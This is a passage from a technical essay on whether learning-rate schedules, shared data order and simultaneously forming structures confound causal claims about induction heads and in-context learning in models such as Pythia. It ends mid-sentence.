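If warmup delays every event by 715 steps, the gaps between events stay the same, so the delay does not by itself undermine the inference from simultaneous change. The schedule becomes a common cause only if it makes events coincide that would otherwise have happened at different times. This could happen if several structures can form only once the learning rate is high enough, so that warmup delays them all until it reaches that rate and they then form together.

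Warmup also changes how far apart structures appear on the logarithmic axes that researchers often use for early training. During a linear warmup, the accumulated learning rate grows with the square of the step number. If one structure needs an accumulated rate of 50 and another needs 350, or seven times as much, they would form in Pythia at about steps 378 and 1,000, a ratio of only 2.6. On a logarithmic axis, they would be half as far apart when plotted by step as when plotted by accumulated rate.

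Some of Olsson and colleagues' evidence counts against the schedule as the whole explanation. Their one-layer models had the same warmup and never showed the bump, so warmup alone is not enough to cause it. When they changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, the phase change in two-layer models came earlier, even though the schedule was the same. The schedule could still affect when the phase change happens in ordinary models.

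### An experiment with induction heads and warmup

Only one experiment seems to have varied the learning-rate schedule to test how it affects induction heads. Qu and Liu describe it in a January 2026 blog post, *Emergence of Induction Head Depends on Learning Rate Schedule*, which they call an early exploration. They trained a two-layer transformer on web text and tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head. Chance on their test was about 0.1.

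They first used a constant learning rate of 0.00006, 0.0006 or 0.006. A lower rate needs more steps to move the weights as far, so they trained for 50,000, 5,000 and 500 steps respectively, which gave every run an accumulated learning rate of 3. None of these runs produced induction heads.

They then added a 100-step warmup before each constant rate. Induction heads now appeared at the middle rate, but still not at the low or high one. Extending the high-rate run to 5,000 steps made no difference. Of the warmup lengths they tried at the middle rate, 100 steps made induction heads emerge fastest. Adding cosine decay after the warmup had little effect.

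If this result holds up, warmup can determine whether induction heads form, as well as when. The most striking comparison is at the middle rate, where warmup at the start of the run reduced the accumulated learning rate by only about 1 per cent but apparently changed the outcome thousands of steps later.

Qu and Liu do not report repeating the runs with different seeds, and nobody appears to have published a replication. Their low and high rates may also have failed for reasons specific to their model and batch size. The largest Pythia models formed induction heads with a peak rate of 0.00012, only twice Qu and Liu's low rate, and the smallest had a peak of 0.001, so no single plateau rate is right for all models.

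General damage to the network could also explain the result. Kosson and colleagues found that skipping warmup does lasting damage to a language model, and a damaged network might fail to form many structures, including induction heads. Qu and Liu's post is evidence that the schedule affects these heads, but it doesn't report an in-context learning score. It therefore doesn't show whether that ability disappeared too, or whether the schedule explains why the heads and the ability arrive together.

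### Which clock to use

To say that an event happened "early" or "at the same time" in two runs, researchers have to choose a measure of training time, such as steps or tokens. Within one run at a constant batch size, both measures give the same relative timing. Across runs, the choice of measure can change which event came first.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, show how much this matters. They trained small language models with different batch sizes (the number of text sequences per step) and context sizes (the number of tokens per sequence), and added six Pythia models. For each they found the step at which the prefix-matching score began its steep rise. Across 35 models, a simple formula fitted these dates well:

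$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Here $U$ is the number of steps, $B$ the batch size and $C$ the context size. (The published constant is 750,000, but $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000.) The number of parameters made no significant difference. Multiplying both sides by $BC$ gives the date in tokens, which is proportional to $B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$.

Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form about 23 per cent earlier in steps but about 55 per cent later in tokens. Someone comparing two such runs could correctly report that the larger batch sped up their formation or that it slowed it down, depending on whether they counted steps or tokens. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient at each step, but doubling it doesn't improve the gradient enough to halve the number of steps needed.

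Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate and a 1 per cent warmup in all of their own runs, so their formula could not include the learning rate. With a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, the warmup lasted about 610 steps, while the formula predicts that the rise starts near step 2,900. In Pythia, it predicts a start near step 400, less than a third of the way through the warmup. The formula fits both kinds of run without accounting for warmup, so the end of warmup is unlikely to trigger induction heads, though warmup could still have a smaller effect on when they form.

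In some theoretical research, accumulated learning rate is the natural measure of training time. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the study whose minimal transformer had 19 changing numbers, treats training as a continuous process with a learning rate of 1, so time and accumulated learning rate are equal. It proves that when only the three numbers that make up the induction head can change, the time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length would make it take about four times as long.

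Aoyama and colleagues, however, found that induction heads form after fewer training steps when contexts are longer. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of this apparent contradiction. In the minimal transformer's task, a longer context adds more item–label pairs to search, and only one is relevant. In ordinary text, a longer context also contains more repeated phrases, which give the model more opportunities to learn copying. Aoyama and colleagues offer the same explanation for their disagreement with another study that used an artificial recall task.

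No clock for training progress is right in general. Qu and Liu's runs had almost the same accumulated learning rate but ended with different structures, so accumulated learning rate does not capture everything the schedule does. It is also less exact with Adam than with plain gradient descent, because Adam rescales the updates. A sensible precaution is to check whether two events still coincide on more than one clock across runs with different settings. If they coincide in tokens at one batch size but not at another, the original coincidence depended on the batch size.

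### What late decay does to comparisons

Schedules can also mislead researchers at the end of a run. In the one-weight model above, the excess loss due to jitter is roughly proportional to the learning rate. Lowering the rate late in training lets the weights settle, so the loss falls even if the network acquires no new mechanism. This happens gradually with cosine decay, but with warmup-stable-decay most of it happens during the final decay phase. The loss can then drop noticeably when the learning rate starts its final decline, which could look like a phase change on a plot.

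Comparing a checkpoint from the middle of a run with the final one therefore mixes what the model learned in between with how much its weights settled. Pythia's learning rate was about 56 per cent of its peak halfway through training and 10 per cent at the end. If the one-weight model were a good guide, the jitter would add five to six times as much to the loss at the midpoint as at the end. A head's score may rise over the second half because the head became more important, or only because it became less noisy.

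The halfway checkpoint of a long run differs from the finished model of a run half as long, even if both saw the same text. Under cosine decay, the short run has lowered its learning rate by then, while the long run is still training at more than half its peak rate. A fairer comparison would train the halfway checkpoint a little further while lowering the rate to its usual final value, and then examine the result. This takes extra computation and gives the checkpoint some additional training.

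In the first public version of Pythia, the learning rate decayed to a tenth of its peak for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters but to zero for the two largest, so comparing finished models across sizes also partly meant comparing schedules. Biderman and colleagues retrained the suite with the same decay rule for all sizes and made other changes, such as using a uniform batch size. They had expected the changes not to affect their findings significantly, and they report that rerunning their analyses confirmed this. Those analyses concerned behaviour such as memorization and gender bias, so they provide only modest reassurance that the changes didn't affect internal structures.

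Late events are not always due to decay. In the retrained suite, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on tasks whose key terms were common in the training data, and only after step 65,000. The learning rate was falling smoothly at that point, but most of the smaller models had the same shape of schedule and largely lacked the pattern, so decay alone does not account for it.

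### Changing the schedule to see what moves

Researchers can test whether a learning-rate schedule determines when an event occurs by changing only the schedule. The runs should share their initial weights, data order, peak learning rate and decay, and differ only in warmup length. A warmup-stable-decay schedule is convenient because its warmup can be changed without altering the peak or the decay, which is why Kosson and colleagues chose a schedule of this type. With cosine decay, changing the warmup length slightly alters the whole curve.

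Different hypotheses then predict different dates. Take an event at step 1,000 of a Pythia run, and halve the warmup from 1,430 steps to 715:

- If the event depends only on how much text the model has seen, it stays at step 1,000.
- If it depends on the accumulated learning rate, it moves to about step 707.
- If it happens when the learning rate reaches 70 per cent of its peak, it moves to about step 500.

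To test a claim about a mechanism, researchers would have to track when both the structure and the ability appear as they change the schedule. If neither time changes, the schedule did not determine when they appeared. If the two times move further apart, the schedule was at least part of the reason they coincided in the original run, and the case that one produced the other becomes much weaker, especially if the ability now appears first. If both times shift together, the schedule affects both, but it could do so by affecting the structure, which then produces the ability, or by affecting each separately. If the two still appeared together under many very different schedules, that would favour the first explanation but not prove it.

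The closest published test, *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), concerns a different part of the network, the readout. These final weights turn a model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. In Pythia, the readout reorganizes between about steps 512 and 1,600, a period that includes the end of the warmup. This matters for dating abilities, because a model may have the information it needs before its readout can express it. Given "The keys to the cabinet", the one-billion-parameter model at step 1,000 scored "is" higher than "are". With the readout from the end of training applied to the same internal state, "are" scored higher.

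A slow readout could therefore make several unrelated abilities seem to emerge together, and later than they did. It could also make an ability seem to emerge later than the structure that supports it. The prefix-matching score depends only on where a head attends, so the readout cannot distort it directly, but the in-context learning score depends on the model's predictions and therefore on the readout.

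To test whether the learning rate sets the readout's timing, He and colleagues trained four 31-million-parameter models from the same starting weights on the same text in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of the usual rate, the usual rate, or four times it. The higher rate made the readout develop earlier and closed the gap between the model's outputs and the information inside it sooner, with little effect on the final loss. The fourth model was trained at the usual rate with the warmup halved from 1,430 to 715 steps, and the reorganization did not happen any earlier.

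So the learning rate determined when an early change occurred, but the length of the warmup apparently did not. The warmup result is the weaker of the two. If the accumulated learning rate determined the timing, halving the warmup would move an event by at most about 360 steps. He et al. could easily have missed a shift that small, because they trained each model only once and analysed 16 checkpoints of each. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on induction heads while also measuring in-context learning.

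## Models that share training data, data order or seeds

He and colleagues trained their four models on the same text in the same order, so that only the setting they varied could explain differences between the models. But sharing text and order also weakens the evidence when models agree. If dozens of models go through a transition at the same point in training while processing the same text, that text might be the cause.

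Much of the evidence on induction heads has this weakness. Olsson and colleagues state in a footnote that all their models trained on the same tokens in the same order, except in experiments that varied the dataset. They add in a fuller description that the larger models used an improved version of the small models' dataset. By this account, the 34 models saw only about three different sequences of text between them, and one of those was entirely books.

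The original Pythia suite has the same design. Biderman and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and another eight on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Every model within a set saw the same data in the same order, so the sixteen models were trained on only two sequences of text.

### Ten models, one order

Suppose a structure and an ability are unrelated, but a dense stretch of repetitive text speeds up the development of both. If such a stretch comes early in training, the two appear together. Otherwise, they appear at different times. Suppose also that one in five random orderings of the data contains such a stretch.

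Ten models trained on a single ordering either all meet the stretch or all miss it, so the chance that all ten show the coincidence is 1 in 5. For ten models trained on ten independent orderings, the chance is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{10} \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

If the structure produces the ability, the two should appear together in all ten models under either design. Seeing them do so therefore favours that hypothesis over an unlucky ordering by 5 to 1 if the models share one data order, and by about 10 million to 1 if each model has its own. The ratios differ because training more models on the same ordering doesn't test the data-driven explanation again.

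Estimates of timing have the same problem. Say that the gap between two events varies from run to run, with variance $\sigma_o^2$ due to the data order and $\sigma_w^2$ due to the initial weights. The variance of the average gap over $n$ runs is then

$$\sigma_o^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n} \;\;\text{(one shared order)} \qquad\qquad \frac{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_w^2}{n} \;\;\text{(a new order for each run)}$$

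If each source typically shifts the gap by 100 steps, the average over ten models has a standard error of about 105 steps with a shared order and about 45 with separate orders. Training more models on the shared order cannot bring the standard error below 100 steps.

All ten runs still use the same text, though, just in different orders. If repetition is common throughout the Pile, every ordering will contain plenty of it, which could speed up both changes in all ten runs.

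### How plausible is an unlucky stretch of text?

A rate of one ordering in five is far too high for well-shuffled data. Each Pythia training step uses 1,024 sequences. If a tenth of all sequences were highly repetitive and the shuffle were thorough, their share in any 100 consecutive steps would nearly always be between 9.8 and 10.2 per cent. A single unusual batch might still disturb a run, but chance is unlikely to produce a long stretch of unusual text.

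There is also direct evidence against shared data order as the explanation for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues' modified two-layer model was trained on the same text in the same order as the ordinary one, but its phase change came earlier, so a stretch of text at a fixed place in the sequence could not have triggered both changes. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained the 14-million-parameter Pythia model on the Pile in a different order, and induction heads formed again.

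I would worry more about models whose developers change the data on purpose partway through.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, note that the developers of Llama 3 adjusted the mix of sources during training, and that OLMo 2 had a long first stage followed by a shorter one with more high-quality text. Models trained on the same recipe of this kind switch to the new data at the same point, and several abilities may improve there only because the data changed.

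### What each kind of replication rules out

Runs can differ in their initial weights, in the order of their data and in the content of that data. Each difference tests a different rival explanation:

| What differs between runs | Explanation it tests | What could still explain the coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The starting weights happened to favour both changes | Data order, data content, training settings |
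| Data order | A particular stretch of text set off both changes | Initial weights, data content, training settings |
| Data content | Something peculiar to one collection of text produced both changes | Initial weights, features common to all the collections, training settings |

Olsson and colleagues' books-only models make it unlikely that the phase change depends on particular content in the small models' usual dataset, such as the Python code that made up about a tenth of it. But novels repeat names and phrases just as web pages do, so repetition in general could still be a common cause.

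Training on different data also changes the data order. This isn't a problem if the result stays the same, because agreement between runs that differ in several ways is evidence against attributing the result to any of the factors that changed. If the result changes, researchers have to vary one factor at a time to find out why.

### Fifty Pythia runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia suite to measure how much chance affects training. With the five existing runs, this gave ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. The new runs kept the original training settings.

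Each seed changed the initial weights and the data order together. It also changed the training sequences, because the training program shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences. The same document may therefore follow different text in different runs, which affects in-context learning because the model uses that earlier text as context.

Most of the results were stable across seeds. Models of the same size improved along similar paths on multiple-choice tests, although they often disagreed on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues also used 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance, to sort the checkpoints into five states. Almost all runs passed through the states in a simple sequence, and at most sizes they changed state at similar steps. The 160-million-parameter models all first changed state at step 2,000.

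Accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000 across model sizes and seeds, close to when induction heads appear in Pythia. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that core functions emerge at a consistent stage of training regardless of model size or seed. With fifty runs, it is very unlikely that an unusual data order or set of initial weights explains when accuracy improved. The runs are weaker evidence about induction heads, because van der Wal and colleagues took the timing of those heads from earlier research instead of measuring it in each run.

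All of the runs also used the same learning-rate schedule, so they don't test its effect. This matters because the models' internal representations of linguistic information changed fastest around step 2,000, shortly after the warmup ended, and the rate of change then declined roughly in line with the learning rate.

Such consistency makes it harder to test whether runs that form a structure earlier also gain an ability earlier, because the test needs runs that differ in timing. Van der Wal and colleagues acknowledge that early transitions may be too similar across seeds to show whether the transitions are related to circuits, and suggest that experiments that intervene in training may be necessary.

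### The two runs that went wrong

Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers. Their loss spiked, their accuracy dropped suddenly, and they fell back into earlier states. Both had left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy dropped. None of the 40 smaller runs was an outlier by the same test.

Each seed changed both the data order and the initial weights, so comparing the 410-million-parameter runs cannot show which of the two caused the trouble. The published data files suggest that each seed fixed the same data order at every model size. If so, the smaller models processed the same text in the same order without trouble, and the order alone was not enough to cause it.

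An average over ten seeds would hide much of this. Biderman, Khan and colleagues observe in their position paper that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat anything specific to one seed as noise. That is reasonable for learning what usually happens, but the two failed runs might be the most useful for finding out what the later stages of training depend on.

Van der Wal and colleagues also released six runs at 160 million parameters, three varying only the data order and three varying only the initial weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these runs to study which kinds of text contribute most to a model's learning at each stage of training. The broad pattern held under both kinds of change. It may have been somewhat more sensitive to data order, but that difference is tentative because there were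 only three runs of each kind.

Data order can affect how a model handles unfamiliar inputs even when it doesn't affect accuracy on familiar ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes models trained with three data orders and five sets of initial weights. Neither factor affected accuracy on the kind of data used in training, but both affected accuracy on other kinds, to a similar degree.

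### Why researchers share the order on purpose

Biderman and colleagues trained all the Pythia models in each set on the same data in the same order to compare models of different sizes. This rules out differences in the training text as an explanation for differences between a large model and a small one.

In the larger Pythia models, a link between accuracy and term frequency emerged after step 65,000. Every size had seen the same text in the same order, so the text alone cannot explain why only the larger models changed. But the fact that they changed at about the same time is much less informative, because they all saw the same text around step 65,000, and that text may have triggered the change. The PolyPythias runs cannot settle whether it did, because their largest models have only 410 million parameters.

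A fixed, published data order also allows controlled retraining. Biderman and colleagues returned to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated the rest of the run on the same text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced the models' measured gender bias. If they had compared models trained on two different datasets, other differences between the datasets could have produced the result.

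A suite could have both advantages if its developers trained every model size on each of several data orders. Researchers could then compare sizes within an order and check whether the result held across orders, but each added order would require training every size again.

### Moving and removing text

The most direct test of a data-driven explanation would be to move a stretch of text to another part of the run and see whether the transition moves too. Nobody appears to have done exactly this for induction heads, but two studies have done something similar.

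Elgaar and Amiri trained Pythia models on a fixed set of samples from the Pile, either in random order or sorted by a linguistic score, such as how common the words are or how early in life people learn them. Sorting changes the data order far more than reshuffling does. Sorting by word frequency, for instance, put more computer code near the beginning and more general web text near the end. Using the same kind of weight statistics as van der Wal and colleagues, they found that the models went through the same sequence of phases whatever the data order, but the time spent in each phase differed.

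Data order can affect when a phase begins without determining which phase comes next. But the phases are broad, so a shift in one does not show that any particular circuit formed earlier or later.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked at induction heads directly. They first estimated how much each training sample $z$ contributed to a head:

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

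Here $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, $f$ measures how well the head performs its task, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The gradients are taken only with respect to the head's own weights. The result estimates how $f$ would change if the sample counted for slightly more in training. The highest-scoring samples were full of repetition, including XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless repeated characters.

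They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period in which the heads form. Cancelling the updates from the most influential samples, at most a tenth of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to randomly chosen samples had little effect.

The influential samples were spread evenly over the training steps, which would be unexpected if a special stretch of text triggered the induction heads. Chen and colleagues also replaced these samples with influential samples from other steps, and the result was clearly different from replacing them with random samples. Induction scores still rose noticeably when they cancelled the updates from a random 95 per cent of all samples. The amount of repetitive text a model has processed seems to matter, rather than when in the run it processed any particular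 piece.

This makes shared data order a minor concern for induction heads, but shared data content is still a serious one. In-context learning rose and fell with the heads in these experiments, and Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that the two are linked. But repetitive text might strengthen induction heads and separately teach the model other ways to use its context. Removing that text would then slow both, even if neither depended on the other. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to intervene on the heads without changing the training text.

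## Many structures changing at the same time

Much of a network changes early in training. When a structure and an ability appear together, any other structure that formed in the same period could have produced the ability, even if neither the learning rate nor the training text explains why they appeared together.

Suppose five structures form in the same window of training in which a model gains an ability. The ability might depend on any one of them or on any combination, which makes $2^5 - 1 = 31$ possibilities. All 31 predict that the ability appears in that window, so the timing can't distinguish between them.

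Even when only one structure develops alongside an ability, three causal graphs are possible. The structure may produce the ability, a common cause may produce both, or the ability may come first and lead training to build the structure. In the last case, the model might first use earlier text in a cruder way than induction heads do, for example by raising the probability of every word that has already appeared. Most of its remaining mistakes would then be about which of those words comes next, and the updates that correct them would build induction heads.

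When several structures change at the same time, the possible causal relationships between them and an ability can combine. One structure may contribute to the ability only because another depends on it, as an induction head depends on a previous-token head, or two structures may each supply part of the ability. Researchers can tell some of these cases apart by suppressing copying or freezing parts of the network during training, but not by observing an ordinary training run.

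### Learning to compose layers

Olsson and colleagues raise one possible common cause, a general ability to combine layers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its own output to them, so a later head can use what an earlier head wrote, which is called composition. Induction heads depend on composition, but so does any other mechanism with steps in different layers. Induction heads might therefore account for only part of the gain in in-context learning.

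The phase change is broad. Olsson and colleagues measured how well each checkpoint predicted the same 10,000 tokens, taken from different texts, and reduced each checkpoint's results to the two numbers that captured the most variation. In models with more than one layer, the path these numbers trace over training turns sharply during the phase change. A general change such as composition could explain this turn at least as well as one kind of head could.

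Four changes occur in the same window: induction heads form, the in-context learning score changes, the loss has a bump, and the training trajectory turns. The last three are not independent evidence, because they are all calculated from the model's losses on tokens, and a large enough improvement in prediction would show up in all of them. Only the prefix-matching score, which is used to identify the heads, is measured inside the network.

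Composition weakens the case for induction heads only if it improves in-context learning without going through them. If learning to compose produced the heads and the heads produced the ability, composition would be an earlier step in the same causal chain. The altered architecture that made the phase change come earlier helps separate these possibilities, because it lets a single head match on the preceding token without help from another layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, so the gain does not require composition. If other mechanisms that need composition supplied much of the gain in deeper models, that part of the gain should have appeared at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues report that in-context learning formed earlier, as they would expect if induction heads were the main mechanism.

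"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports experiments that removed heads from small attention-only models at different points in training. From the start of the phase change to the end of the run, almost all in-context learning in those models depended on the induction heads, which leaves little for a rival mechanism to explain. The paper has no such experiments for its full-scale models. It rates the evidence from the altered architecture as weak for those models, because induction heads may provide only a minimum of in-context learning, with other mechanisms adding to it.

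### Heads that change roles

Function-vector heads are the best-documented rival for few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt identified them with prompts containing ten worked examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts. A head's function-vector score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

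$$S_{FV}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; h := \bar h) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $\bar h$ is the average output. A high score means that this one head's output carries enough information about the task to help the model when its prompt no longer shows the task.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 per cent of heads by function-vector score with the top 2 per cent by induction score in each of 12 models. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high by function-vector score.

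This correlation can make even the results of removing heads misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell further than when they removed random heads, which looks like causal evidence that few-shot learning depends on induction heads. They then repeated the experiment but kept any head whose function-vector score was in the top 2 per cent. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

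The earlier result therefore came mostly from heads with both properties. Researchers who did not know about function vectors would have had no reason to run the second experiment, and would have attributed the result to the wrong property of those heads.

Function-vector scores rise much later than induction scores in Pythia, but this difference in timing does not cleanly separate the two kinds of head. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Many of the heads that ended as strong function-vector heads had early induction scores comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

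The heads that form in the early window include at least two groups that develop differently later in training, and an induction score taken at that point does not distinguish them. Removing every head with a high induction score at step 1,000 would also remove many heads that later become function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt favour the explanation that induction is a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism. The other explanation is that a function-vector head combines induction with something else, and its induction score falls only because its attention spreads as it develops other functions. They find problems with both. The stepping-stone account does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The combination account suggests that such heads should matter less, but removing them still hurts few-shot accuracy considerably. If the combination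 account is right for even some heads, another mechanism may have been developing inside them during the early window without affecting the induction score.

### Copying words instead of tokens

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second alternative, concept-level induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. Ordinary induction heads copy one token at a time, and models often split a word into several tokens. For example, "waxwing" may become "w", "ax" and "wing".

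To find heads that copy whole words, Feucht and colleagues used a prompt in which a string of random tokens ended with a word like "waxwing", and then repeated the string up to the word's first token. They took a head's output from the position just before the repeated word and inserted it into a prompt with no repetition. If this raised the probability of "ax", which was two tokens after that position, the head was probably carrying the whole word. To score ordinary induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the very next token. The two scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated in all four models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

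When Feucht and colleagues removed the token-level heads from Llama-2-7b, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate lists of words and give synonyms. When they removed the concept-level heads instead, it could copy nonsense but did badly at translation, synonyms and antonyms. With 32 token-level heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it had been asked to copy exactly. The results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear-cut.

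The prefix-matching test uses random tokens, so it is a poor way to find heads that copy meaning. A researcher who plots only prefix-matching scores could miss a second copying mechanism that formed at the same time.

Llama-2-7b could still copy ordinary English words after losing either kind of head, because it could use the other. A researcher who removed only one kind and saw no change might conclude that it contributed nothing, although both may have contributed in the intact model. To test for this, the researcher would have to remove both kinds together, and so would need to know that both exist.

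Feucht and colleagues also looked at checkpoints of OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. In OLMo, some of the strongest concept-level heads had first scored highly on copying single tokens, much as function-vector heads first behave like induction heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia. Concept-level and function-vector scores are weakly correlated, and in each of the two Llama models they tested, the same head ranks first on both scores. In translation, however, transplanting the output of concept-level heads from one prompt to another changed which word the model gave, while transplanting the output of function-vector heads changed the language it used.

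### How much changes around one turning point

These rivals are known only because somebody designed a test for each. Crosscoders offer a way to look for structures without naming them first. A crosscoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train to describe a model's internal state as a combination of features. Each feature is a direction in that state, ideally one that is active for a single recognizable pattern, such as plural nouns. Applied to many checkpoints at once, it uses the same list of features for all of them:

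$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c} W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{c}(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^{c}(x) = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^{c}$$

Here $a^c(x)$ is the internal state of checkpoint $c$ on a token $x$, and $f(x)$ lists how active each feature is. The function $\sigma$ sets most activities to zero, so only a few features describe each token. Each checkpoint has its own decoder $W^c_{\text{dec}}$, which turns those activities into an estimate $\hat a^c(x)$ of that checkpoint's state. If a feature is absent from a checkpoint, training shrinks its entry in that checkpoint's decoder to nearly zero. The size of the entry is therefore a measure of how strong the feature is at that checkpoint.

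*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 features. Some features existed in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 but reached full strength at many different times. Features also changed direction around this step, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions.

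Pythia's induction heads appear at about step 1,000, when its few-shot accuracy also starts to rise. That step also falls within the warmup and the period when models with different seeds grow apart. A feature picked at random from those Ge and colleagues found would have a good chance of starting to form at about the same time as the few-shot ability. The shared timing is therefore much weaker evidence for any particular structure, including induction heads.

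Induction also appears later in training when it is dated by features rather than heads. Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out 230 previous-token features and 827 induction features in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The previous-token features appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, but most of the induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This is consistent with the earlier date for induction heads, because an induction feature is a pattern of activity at one middle layer on ordinary text, whereas the prefix-matching score measures where a head attends among random tokens. But "induction" evidently covers structures that form at very different times, so a researcher could match an ability to whichever structure's timing fitted best.

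A crosscoder can also make one structure look like several. Ge and colleagues found three features that were all active on long stretches of repeated text. Each appeared and disappeared abruptly, covering a different part of training. After step 2,000, almost exactly one feature represented this concept at each checkpoint, and larger crosscoders split the concept into more features. The abrupt changes therefore came at least partly from how the crosscoder divided a lasting concept. Ge and colleagues describe such splitting as rare and mostly confined to features that are active often, so it probably does not explain the general turning point, but it makes any count of newly formed features uncertain.

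Besides timing, crosscoders can help show which features contribute to a task. Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to a grammatical task, such as choosing "are" after "The teachers near the desk". Three features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. Removing a few dozen of the top features was enough to disrupt performance, which narrows the list of candidates in a way that timing cannot. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compared two or three checkpoints at a time, similarly found that more abstract grammatical features replaced detectors for particular tokens, even after accuracy had levelled off.

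### Why unrelated curves correlate

Two quantities that both rise over training will correlate even if they are unrelated. This is a problem when many structures change together and researchers try to find the important ones by measuring how closely each structure's curve follows the ability's curve.

Suppose each curve consists of a steady upward trend plus its own random fluctuations. Let $V$ be the variance that the trend produces across the checkpoints and $N$ the variance of the fluctuations. If both curves have the same $V$ and $N$, the correlation between them is about

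$$r \approx \frac{V}{V + N}$$

The fluctuations are independent, so all of this correlation comes from the trends. If the trend accounts for nine tenths of each curve's variance, unrelated curves have a correlation of about 0.9. Adding checkpoints only makes the estimate of this misleading correlation more precise.

A small example shows what happens when researchers compare changes between neighbouring checkpoints instead of levels. The scores here are invented:

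| Checkpoint | Structure score | Ability score | Change in structure | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The two scores have a correlation of 0.96, but the changes in them have a correlation of exactly 0, because a large change in the structure is as likely to accompany a small change in the ability as a large one. A steady trend adds the same amount to every change in a score, and adding a constant doesn't affect correlation, so correlating the changes removes the trend's effect.

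This remedy fails when both scores jump at once, as they might in a phase change, which is the case that matters most for developmental evidence. If we add a sixth checkpoint at which both scores jump by 10, the correlation between their changes rises from 0 to 0.93, and that single jump accounts for nearly all of it. A common cause could produce the jump just as well as a direct link could. Taking changes also doesn't remove a curved trend. If both scores rise quickly at first and slowly later, their changes will both start large and shrink, so they will still be correlated.

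Comparing changes between checkpoints can also hide a real link between a structure and an ability. If the structure improves the ability only after a delay, the two will change at different checkpoints. Each change also combines the measurement errors of two checkpoints, which can obscure a weak relationship.

Another remedy is partial correlation, which measures how closely two curves agree after allowing for a third quantity $z$, such as the training step or the overall loss:

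$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If two curves each have a correlation of 0.9 with the training step and 0.81 with each other, their partial correlation given the step is 0, so their link to the step can account for the whole association. But researchers can adjust only for quantities they have thought of and measured, so they can't adjust for a general ability to compose layers without a way to measure it. Adjusting for the loss may also remove part of the effect they are looking for, if a structure lowers the loss by improving the ability being studied.

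### A more careful study at a billion parameters

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) applied both remedies to the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The model's task was to close nested brackets of several types in the right order. Ji, Wang and Sun divided the model into 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers) and used interventions to identify a 26-component circuit for the task.

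They then asked whether a component becomes more important to the model's predictions as those predictions become more sensitive to its weights. To measure importance, they removed the component and recorded how far the predictions moved. To measure sensitivity, they considered small random changes to its weights. For changes of size $r$, the predictions move on average by about

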